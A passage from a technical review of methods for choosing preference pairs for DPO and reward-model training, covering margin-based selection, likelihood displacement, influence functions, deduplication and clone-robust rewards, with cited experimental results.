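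Their method, BeeS, combines an external and an implicit margin. The external margin comes from a public Skywork reward model, and the implicit one from a small Llama model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. BeeS converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1, where −2 or less becomes 0 and an upper limit set from the data becomes 1. It then treats these numbers as independent probabilities that the label is right:

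$$p = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}} + (1-p_{\text{ex}})(1-p_{\text{im}})}$$

If the upper limit is 8, a pair with margins of 7 and −1 gets 0.9 and 0.1, which combine to 0.5. A pair with two margins of 5 gets 0.7 twice, which combine to 0.84. Moderate margins that agree therefore combine to a higher value than one large margin and one negative one.

To compare rules, Deng and colleagues used each one to select 2,000 pairs from three datasets, including one of Reddit summaries, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset with DPO. GPT-4 judged the results against reference answers:

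| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
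| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest combined score (BeeS) | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Neither margin was reliable alone. Selecting pairs by implicit margin did worse than selecting them at random on the summaries, and selecting by external margin did slightly worse than random on Anthropic-HH. The combined score did well on all three datasets.

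The table also shows that "hard" covers two kinds of pair. Training on pairs with margins near zero gave somewhat worse results than training on random pairs, while training on pairs with strongly negative margins gave far worse results. During training, the loss stayed high on near-zero pairs but fell as quickly on negative pairs as on positive ones, so the model learned the negative pairs easily and became worse by doing so. This is more consistent with wrong or contrary labels than with limited model capacity.

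In a larger test with 6,000 pairs, BeeS raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 4.6 to 10.5 points over random selection and by about 4 points over the full data. The test covered two Llama 3 models and two versions of UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues ran each experiment once, but the gains over random selection are several times larger than those of the small-margin rule.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. The usual loss treats every label as certain. Labelling each pair many times would give a probability $p$ that people prefer the chosen response, which the loss could use instead. For a pair with margin $m$, these two losses differ by $(1-p)\,m$. Lin and colleagues conclude that the difference is smallest when $p$ is high and consistent across pairs.

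That conclusion assumes that $p$ and $m$ vary independently, but in the Bradley–Terry model $p = \sigma(m)$. The difference is then $m/(1+e^m)$, which is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at about 0.28 near a margin of 1.3 and falls to 0.07 at a margin of 4. By this measure, tied pairs cause no error and pairs with moderate margins cause the most. The derivation therefore doesn't justify removing the pairs with the smallest margins, and support for the rule has to come from the experiments.

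In those experiments, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, then ranked the same pairs by the absolute difference between the scores it gave the two responses. They trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90% of pairs and used these to train language models by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. A Llama 2 model won 80.1% of comparisons with the full data, 80.5% with the best random subset and 89.8% with the top 60% of pairs. A Mistral model won 64.3% with the full data, 68.8% with the best random subset and 75.0% with the top 50%. Performance fell when they kept fewer pairs than this, which they attribute to the remaining preferences being too simple. When they instead kept the pairs with the smallest differences, reward-model accuracy dropped below 50%.

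However, selection hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, but made them more confident. A more confident reward model gives larger differences in reward, so the language model will move further from the reference model if the penalty for drifting stays the same. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these larger differences, and a lower penalty could have had the same effect. This doesn't explain the result of the team's DPO test, where selection raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%, because DPO uses no separate reward model.

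### Why the rules disagree

Some of the conflict arises because the rules use margins from different models. A large implicit margin from the model in training means that it has already learned the pair. When the margin comes from a separate model trained on other pairs from the same dataset, a large value means that the label fits the dataset's general pattern and that a new model can probably learn it. The most useful pair is one that the model can learn but hasn't yet, so both margins can matter at once. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) builds on this idea with a score called alignment potential, which measures how far the current model's implicit margin falls short of the external margin. The score therefore favours pairs that a reward model separates clearly and the model in training does not.

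Subset size accounts for some of the rest. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* compares its method with Selective DPO, which had a lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate than random selection on three of four datasets. But that comparison kept only 10% of the pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues keep about half and warn that keeping far fewer leaves only the simplest examples. The paper also says Selective DPO selects pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not the procedure Gao and colleagues describe.

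Two results on UltraFeedback are harder to reconcile. Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins cut the win rate from 82.9% to 37.0%. The small-margin rule also selects such pairs first, yet it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 17.5% to 19.5%. The two teams trained different models on different numbers of pairs, about 2,000 and 6,000, but these differences seem unlikely to reverse such a large effect.

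The scoring models are a more plausible cause. Deng and colleagues used a scorer trained on UltraFeedback itself, so a strongly negative margin marks a label that conflicts with the rest of the dataset. The other team used a scorer trained differently. Its negative margins may often reflect differences in how the scorer and UltraFeedback rank responses, in which case the labels could be sound and informative. Training the same model on subsets chosen by each scorer would test this explanation.

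Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to remove such complications by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true rewards. Pairs with large reward gaps worked better than pairs with small ones for reward models, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest when the base model was small, and it persisted when they added noise to the rewards. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. These results strongly support choosing pairs with large *external* margins, but the study didn't test rules based on implicit margins.

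A large gap isn't always necessary, either. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* reports that training on the 33% of samples with high-quality responses and little variation between them matched or beat training on the full dataset on three benchmarks. Margins can't distinguish two good answers from two poor ones that are equally close, but the good pair may be more useful because DPO also learns from the text of the chosen response.

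Removing pairs with strongly negative margins is the safest of these choices on current evidence, provided the scorer suits the dataset. The case for selecting pairs with large external margins is also good, at least for small models. Selecting pairs with small margins has shown modest gains over random selection. The gradient argument doesn't explain these gains well, because the margins come from a different model.

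### When the responses are too alike

The margin can grow even as the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1 before training, then 0.1 and 0.01 after. The ratio has grown from 2 to 10, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model is now half as likely to produce the chosen response, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

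Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, but those responses can also mean the opposite. In one experiment, the team trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained probability.

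The explanation lies in how a language model represents words. It gives each possible next word a vector, and a word becomes more likely when its vector points in the same direction as the model's internal state. Training on a pair pushes that state along the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is $(2, 1)$, "Never" is $(2.5, 0)$ and "Yes" is $(-2, 1)$, where the first number represents negation and the second mildness. The push is $(2,1) - (2.5,0) = (-0.5, 1)$. Its dot product is $-1.25$ with "Never", 0 with "No" and 2 with "Yes", so "Yes" gains most. The two negative answers share most of their meaning, which cancels in the subtraction. (Real training also changes the word vectors themselves, which this example ignores.)

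For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the *centred hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at every position in the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2 = -\,H_c \cdot (H_c - H_r)$$

A higher score means the responses are more alike and displacement is likely to be worse. If $H_c = (3,0)$, a rejected response with $H_r = (0,3)$ scores −9, while one with $H_r = (3,1)$ scores 0. Length also affects the score, because a longer response adds more vectors to its sum. With the same $H_c$, a rejected response with $H_r = (6,0)$ scores 9. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalised version when they filter data.

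To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the two responses and the similarity of their final internal vectors, did not predict the effect.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each generate two responses to each prompt in a set of such requests. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to rank responses of the same type. In over 70% of the resulting pairs, both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal through DPO made refusals in general less likely. Llama 3's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%,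 and a Gemma model's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. In most of the removed pairs, both responses refused or both complied. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares. Adding a loss term that directly trains the model to produce the chosen responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. The main comparison does not include training on a random 5% of pairs, so training on fewer pairs could by itself have limited the damage, but that would not explain why refusals increased.

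Selecting large margins doesn't reliably prevent displacement. In 2025 Deng and colleagues trained a Mistral model on 6,000 high-margin pairs with $\beta = 0.01$, which allows the model to move far from its reference. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses from −600 to −4,600. The margin grew, but the model sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and its win rate dropped by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data avoided the problem.

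Whether a developer should remove a pair of similar responses therefore depends on how they will use it. DPO changes the probabilities of the responses, so training on two near-identical refusals can do harm even if the label is correct. A reward model only scores responses, so the same pair may teach it a fine distinction without making any response less likely.

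## Pairs judged by their effect on held-out data

Margins measure how a model scores a pair, but not how training on the pair changes the model. The direct way to measure that effect is to train once with the pair and once without it, then compare the losses on a held-out validation set. Doing this for every pair in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,001 training runs. *Influence functions* use a single trained model to estimate how removing each pair would change the validation loss.

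The influence of a pair is the estimated change in validation loss from removing it. If it is positive, removal would raise the loss, so the pair is helpful. If it is negative, the pair is harmful. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

### Deriving the formula

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss over $N$ pairs, and let $\ell_k$ be the loss on pair $k$. Now give that pair a small extra weight $\varepsilon$:

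$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$$

Every pair starts with a weight of $1/N$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes pair $k$. At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_k = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the pair therefore shifts the parameters by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the validation loss gives the influence:

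$$I_k = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k$$

The training gradient gives the direction in which the pair pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into how far the parameters would move if the pair were removed, and the validation gradient converts that movement into a change in validation loss. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this uses two linear approximations, one for the parameters' response and one for the validation loss.

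To see why the Hessian matters, suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is $(1,1)$, and two pairs have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Without the Hessian, the pairs look equally influential. If the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, the influences are $0.1/N$ and $10/N$. Removing the first pair hardly changes the first parameter because the rest of the dataset strongly constrains it, while removing the second pair changes the second parameter much more because little else constrains it.

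The weight on a preference pair's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair the model has already learned well has almost no influence.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Even with only 42 million trainable parameters, the Hessian would fill about 7 petabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but language-model training usually stops earlier. Researchers often add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted.

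The conjugate gradient method finds $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ step by step, using only products of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without building the matrix. Min and colleagues instead use DataInf, an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients. They also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so the gradients of their 15,000 training pairs take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 2.4 terabytes.

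The crudest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. Influence then becomes the dot product of the training and validation gradients, a measure known as *gradient similarity*.

### Removing the most harmful pairs

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Daniel Fein and Gabriela Aranguiz-Dias used the conjugate gradient method to estimate the influence of each of roughly 8,500 summary pairs from the TL;DR preference dataset. They left out the original posts to save compute, so their reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, could learn which style of summary people liked but not whether a summary was accurate. They averaged each pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained the model from its original checkpoint.

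Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5% compared with the full dataset, but this gain was not statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Removing 15% of the pairs left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset.

Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it did well at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful cut the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs. However, the two rankings agreed strongly about which pairs were worst and hardly at all about which were best. Two methods that remove mostly the same pairs should give similar results, so influence's advantage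 over gradient similarity at 10% removal may be due to chance.

### Why the middle of the ranking did best

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the pairs with the highest influence scores are not the best ones to keep, although they would be if the scores were accurate. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and trained two small models with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored the training pairs by gradient similarity, which they call exact influence, split them into three equal groups, and continued training separately on each group.

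Training on the lowest-scoring third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. A negative margin means the model learned to prefer the rejected responses, so many of these pairs probably contradicted the rest of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe the pairs as largely uninformative, but uninformative pairs would have left the margin roughly where it was.

With the highest-scoring third, the test loss fell and then rose while the average margin kept growing, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as overfitting to a narrow set of preferences. The loss and average margin can rise together if the model becomes very confident about some pairs and gets others wrong. For example, if two test pairs each have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If the margins change to 8 and −2, the average margin rises to 3 and the average loss rises to 1.06. Only the middle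 third lowered the loss and raised the margin throughout.

One proposed explanation for why the highest-scoring pairs are worse than the middle ones is that noisy validation labels make extreme scores unreliable. Random errors would make the highest-scoring pairs less useful than their scores suggest, but those pairs should still be more useful on average than pairs with lower scores. Gradient size may be a better explanation. Pairs with large gradients tend to have extreme dot products, and they also move the model furthest at each step. The highest-scoring pairs did lower the test loss at first, so stopping earlier or using a lower learning rate might have prevented the later damage.

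The *truncated influence function* turns the finding into a rule. It equals 1 for pairs to keep and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{TIF}_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_{\text{small}} < I_k < \delta_{\text{large}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two thresholds are percentiles of the influence scores, chosen by the developer.

### Two cheaper scores

Scoring 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama took about 10 hours on an H100 GPU, even with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose two substitutes that need no gradients.

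*LossDiff* compares the current model, with parameters $\theta$, to a copy that has also trained on the validation set, with parameters $\theta_{\text{val}}$:

$$\text{LossDiff}_k = \ell_k(\theta) - \ell_k(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

If the loss on a pair falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after validation training, its LossDiff is 0.4, and training on the pair evidently has an effect similar to training on the validation set. The link to influence becomes exact as the training step shrinks. If $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then LossDiff is approximately $\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla\ell_k$, which is gradient similarity multiplied by a constant.

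*IRM* is the current model's implicit reward margin, and computing it requires no validation data. LossDiff-IRM combines the two scores and keeps a pair only if both fall in the middle of their ranges. Keeping the middle 80% on each score left 64% of the pairs for the Llama model.

The main experiments used 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs for training and another 12,227 for validation. A judge model compared each DPO-trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval:

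| Model | Share kept | Full dataset | Random subset | Chosen by reward-model margin | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

Subsets chosen by LossDiff-IRM beat random subsets of the same size by 7 to 12 points, and subsets with large external margins by 2 to 6 points. The paper's headline gain of 13.58% over the full data is a relative improvement. For the Llama model, the average gain across four benchmarks was about 8.8 percentage points.

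Training on the training and validation sets together gave no consistent improvement, so access to extra data doesn't explain these gains. Most of the benefit for the Llama model came from LossDiff, which reached 84.4% on its own. IRM alone reached 77.3%, slightly below the result of training on the full dataset. The discarded pairs also had some value, since a Llama model trained only on them won 61% of comparisons with the model it started from.

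### What the scores depend on

Because influence depends on the validation set, a developer can choose one that exposes a particular fault. Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of the labels in their Anthropic-HH training pairs to favour longer responses. They then built a validation set in which the chosen responses were both helpful and short. Influence scores were better at detecting the flipped pairs than GPT-4o or standard outlier-detection methods.

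The same design can penalise good labels. If every validation pair favours a short answer, a training pair that correctly prefers a longer one may look harmful. Min and colleagues also applied their method to the original Anthropic-HH labels and had annotators check 100 flagged pairs. The annotators judged 47 mislabelled, so deleting all 100 would have removed more acceptable labels than wrong ones.

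Random errors in the validation set matter less. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of its labels, the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 87.1% to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% from training on the full data. Reward models similarly tolerated random flips in their training labels. Flipping labels at random does not test the effect of a bias that most of the validation labels share.

Influence also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected subsets overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. They conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another, although different rankings alone don't prove this. Gao and colleagues found that several models learned pairs in much the same order, so difficulty may carry over between models better than influence does.

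Scores also go out of date during training. For the small Llama model, the correlation between IRM and gradient similarity was as high as 0.67 early on but only 0.06 after five epochs. The overlap between the pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM and those selected by the truncated influence function also fell, from 77% to 67%. Two random subsets that each contain 64% of the data would overlap by 64%, so if the selected subsets were about that large, the 67% overlap was little better than chance.

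Recomputing the scores at every checkpoint would keep them current, but the training gradients take a lot of compute. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) proposes storing old gradients and recomputing them only for the pairs that currently rank highest.

### Why the scores don't add up

The standard formula estimates a group's influence by adding its members' scores. This fails when pairs can replace each other. If a dataset contains two copies of the only pair about some topic, removing either one does little harm because the other remains. Both get low scores, so a rule that deletes low-scoring pairs may remove both.

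Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, calculated the size of this error for linear regression. With $c$ identical copies of an example,

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

where $h$ is the leverage of one copy, a measure of how strongly it determines the model's prediction for itself. For two copies with $h = 0.01$, the ratio is 2.02, so adding the scores works well. With $h = 0.4$, removing both copies has six times the effect of removing one. The error is therefore worst for rare kinds of example, where the copies are most of the evidence. Reward models are not linear regressions, but the same problem arises whenever one example can replace another.

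Heo and colleagues correct for it by including the curvature of the validation loss. If removing a group $S$ shifts the parameters by $\delta_S$, and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss, the estimate becomes

$$I(S) \approx \sum_{k \in S} I_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_S^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\,\delta_S$$

For two identical pairs, the sum is twice as large as for one, but the second term is four times as large.

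Ignoring these interactions also worsens the choice of which examples to keep, because the highest-scoring ones tend to resemble each other. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples, which have no rejected responses, to train a Llama 3.1 model. Across seven tasks, random selection averaged 63.0, selection by adding up individual scores averaged 57.3, and the corrected method averaged 66.9.

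Another remedy is to recalculate the scores after each removal. Once one copy is gone, the other's score should rise. Hu and colleagues found that this worked better than scoring once, but it can still miss clusters of similar examples. Retraining a language model after each removal would also take too much compute to be practical.

Adding up the estimated influence of individual examples can still be useful for ranking groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that predicted and actual group effects were well correlated on real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were badly wrong. They also showed that this correlation is not guaranteed in general.

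### What the scores cost

LossDiff-IRM needs much less compute than gradient-based influence to score pairs, but it doesn't reduce the total compute for training. Scoring 5,000 pairs took about 5 minutes instead of 10 hours, and scoring the full training set with the 8-billion-parameter Llama took 2 hours and 14 minutes. But before scoring, the procedure trains the model for one epoch on all the training pairs and again on the validation set. If the validation stage also lasts one epoch, the whole procedure takes about a quarter more training than two epochs on the full dataset, so a developer would use it to get a better model.

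Influence may be more worth computing when the aim is to trace a specific fault. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, an open model trained with DPO on 378,341 pairs. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They ranked the training pairs by their contribution to this behaviour, removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model. One ranking used LESS, a form of gradient similarity, with 150 examples of the behaviour as the validation set. Another compared each pair's difference vector, taken from the model's internal activations, with the direction of the unwanted change. A third used a language model's ratings of how toxic the responses were.

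| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | Harmful responses after removing 3,000 pairs | After removing 12,000 | After removing 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Difference vectors | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Without any removal, the rate was 7.6%. Using gradient similarity to remove less than 1% of the dataset more than halved it, with no clear loss on tests of mathematics or instruction-following. But removing another 18,000 pairs after the first 12,000 undid most of the improvement. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradient similarity becomes noisy for pairs that are less like the validation examples. Interactions between the removed pairs could also have contributed, since each pair is scored as if all the others were still there.

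## Exact copies and near-duplicates

Duplicate pairs distort influence scores, so it makes sense to remove them before scoring. But two preference pairs can share a prompt, one response, both responses or only a topic, and a program that removes duplicates needs a rule for which of these count. It applies the rule by comparing a chosen part of each record, called the *key*, and keeping only one record per key.

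### Choosing the key

Suppose a dataset contains a pair in which response A beats response B on some prompt. Which other pairs count as copies of it depends on the key:

| Key | Also counts as a copy | What removal can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Any other pair on that prompt, such as C beats D | Comparisons of different responses |
| Prompt, chosen response and rejected response | Another record of A beating B | Repeated votes |
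| Prompt and both responses, in either order | Also B beating A | Evidence of disagreement |
| Text or embedding within a threshold | Pairs with similar wording | Small differences that change the label |

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the strict prompt key. The researchers kept only unique prompts that the model had not seen in its earlier fine-tuning, which left 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from another public dataset.

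Liu and colleagues removed repeated records across all the sources of the Skywork data, counting records as repeats if they had the same conversation history, chosen response and rejected response. They therefore kept both records when one said "A beats B" and the other "B beats A". Removing repeats suits this merged collection because over 99% of its samples contain text written by language models, and a repeated record is more likely to be the same judgement released twice than a second person's opinion.

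Exact matching misses copies that differ by a space or a capital letter. Zhou and Li (2026) therefore lowercased the prompts for *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models, and stripped everything except letters and digits before comparing them. This step removed 712 of 4,275 prompts. It can also merge different questions, since "What is 8 + 3?" and "What is 8 − 3?" both become "whatis83". This is a risk for *RMGAP* because it draws on mathematics and coding problems, where a symbol can change the answer.

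### Matching similar text

A program can catch copies with small edits by looking for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. A text of 100 words contains 88 runs of 13 words, and changing one word in the middle alters 13 of them, so the two versions still share 75. This method can miss a thorough paraphrase, which may share no runs with the original, and it can wrongly flag texts that only share stock phrases. When Liu and colleagues used 13-word runs to find training pairs that overlapped with test prompts, about 23% of the flagged samples were false alarms.

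Successive pairs from one multi-turn Anthropic-HH conversation can share most of their text, so an n-gram test on the whole record would flag them as near-duplicates even though each pair compares different replies. Testing the replies separately avoids this.

Embeddings can help detect paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. After exact matching, Zhou and Li grouped prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, an angle of about 46 degrees or less, and kept one prompt from each group. This removed another 192 prompts and left 3,371.

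They formed the groups greedily, and the result of a greedy method can depend on the order of the data. Suppose three prompts have vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbouring prompts have a similarity of 0.77, but the outer two have only 0.17. A program that starts with the middle prompt removes both of the others, while one that starts with the first removes only the middle one. The threshold also applies only to the embedding model used, EmbeddingGemma-300M, because another model may give the same two texts quite different similarities.

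### Similar prompts, opposite labels

Similarity between prompts is weak evidence that their labels should agree. For each task in RMGAP, Zhou and Li generated four responses in different styles, then wrote four prompts that each made a different response the best one. One task is to define armed robbery. A short, formal response is better when the prompt requests a precise legal definition, but a long, casual one is better when the prompt is about a safety workshop for teenagers. The same two responses therefore correctly have opposite labels under the two prompts.

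Removing one of these pairs as a near-duplicate teaches the model that one style is better in general. Reward models already struggle with this distinction. The best of the 24 Zhou and Li tested picked the better response in 70% of comparisons.

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and accepted them only if their embedding similarity to the original was at least 0.70. They used the same threshold to decide whether two prompts were redundant and whether they expressed the same preference. A threshold of 0.70 is a reasonable minimum for a paraphrase, but embeddings mostly reflect topic, so changing "formal" to "informal" may reverse the label while leaving the similarity well above 0.70. Zhou and Li also had language models and people check quality.

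Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the difference vector $z$ to $-z$, so two pairs with nearly the same text and opposite labels have difference vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. A program that compares these vectors will not merge the pairs, although one that compares only the text may. The vectors don't show whether the change in wording justified the reversal or an annotator made a mistake, so these pairs are worth rereading.

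Even paraphrases with the same label may not be entirely redundant. In the RMGAP tests, several reward models ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings only 50–60% of the time. Training on several phrasings might make a model more consistent, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Repeated comparisons as votes

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses to the same prompt, and seven prefer A. The dataset has ten records, but only two are distinct. The seven-to-three split determines the Bradley–Terry reward gap, which is $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, so the repeated records are evidence of how strongly people prefer A.

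Removing exact copies with an ordered key leaves one vote for A and one for B, so the best-fitting gap is $\ln(1/1) = 0$ and the preference for A is lost. An unordered key leaves only one record. If the program chooses that record at random, there is a 30% chance that it is a vote for B. Training then exaggerates whichever preference remains, as it does when a filter removes the minority's votes.

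Later filtering can make this worse. If the ten votes split 7–3, deduplication would reduce them to 1–1, and the stricter Skywork filter would then leave at most one vote, because the gold reward model's preference can't match both labels.

A developer can remove the duplicates and preserve the 7–3 vote split by keeping one record of each ordering, with weights of 7 and 3. The training loss is the same as before, but the model processes two records instead of ten. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the same gap of 0.85 but make the whole comparison count as much as one ordinary pair. The choice between these weights depends on how much a comparison with many votes should count relative to the others. Seven votes out of ten and 70 out of 100 imply the same gap, but the estimate from 100 votes is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.22 compared with 0.69 for ten votes.

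These calculations assume that the votes are independent. If someone uploaded one annotator's judgement to two public datasets, the second record adds no evidence and should be removed. You can't tell from the text alone whether two matching records are copies of one judgement or two people agreeing, so the deduplication key should include an annotator or source identifier where one exists. Repeated answers from the same language-model judge add some evidence, but less than independent votes would, because they share that judge's biases.

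### One prompt with many response pairs

Deduplicating by prompt alone removes much more than copies. UltraFeedback has up to six pairs per prompt, and keeping only one discards comparisons that may concern different qualities, such as factual accuracy and sensible answer length.

Adding more response pairs for the same prompts seems to help little in DPO training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, found that enlarging UltraFeedback with more pairs for the same 64,000 prompts did not reliably improve the trained model, whereas adding new prompts helped in a separate test. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, concludes that a varied set of unique prompts worked better than sampling more responses to existing prompts at different temperatures, which control how random the output is.

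These results support spending a fixed budget on new prompts, but they don't show that the additional pairs were duplicates. Some may have followed from other comparisons of the same responses, and others may have taught distinctions that the benchmarks did not measure. The tests also used DPO, and a reward model that has to rank many answers to one prompt could benefit more from the additional pairs. A developer who is short of compute can reasonably keep one pair per prompt, but this may remove more than duplicates.

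### How clones change a reward

Near-duplicate responses can also change which response a reward model prefers, even if every annotator labels honestly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies a principle from voting theory that adding a copy of a candidate should not change the winner. It defines *approximate clones* as responses that lie close together in some feature space and that each annotator values almost equally. Replacing an adjective in a response with a synonym would usually produce an approximate clone.

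Minimizing the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a small penalty on large rewards ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses in the dataset, if the data include comparisons between every two responses. Adding a clone of a response changes these averages because it counts the same opponent twice.

In their example, 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 30% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 64% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 55%. Counting each response as winning half the time against itself, the averages are:

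| Response | Average win rate | After adding an exact clone of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding the clone of C makes B the winner, even though nobody's preferences have changed. B usually beats C and A usually loses to C, so counting C twice helps B and hurts A.

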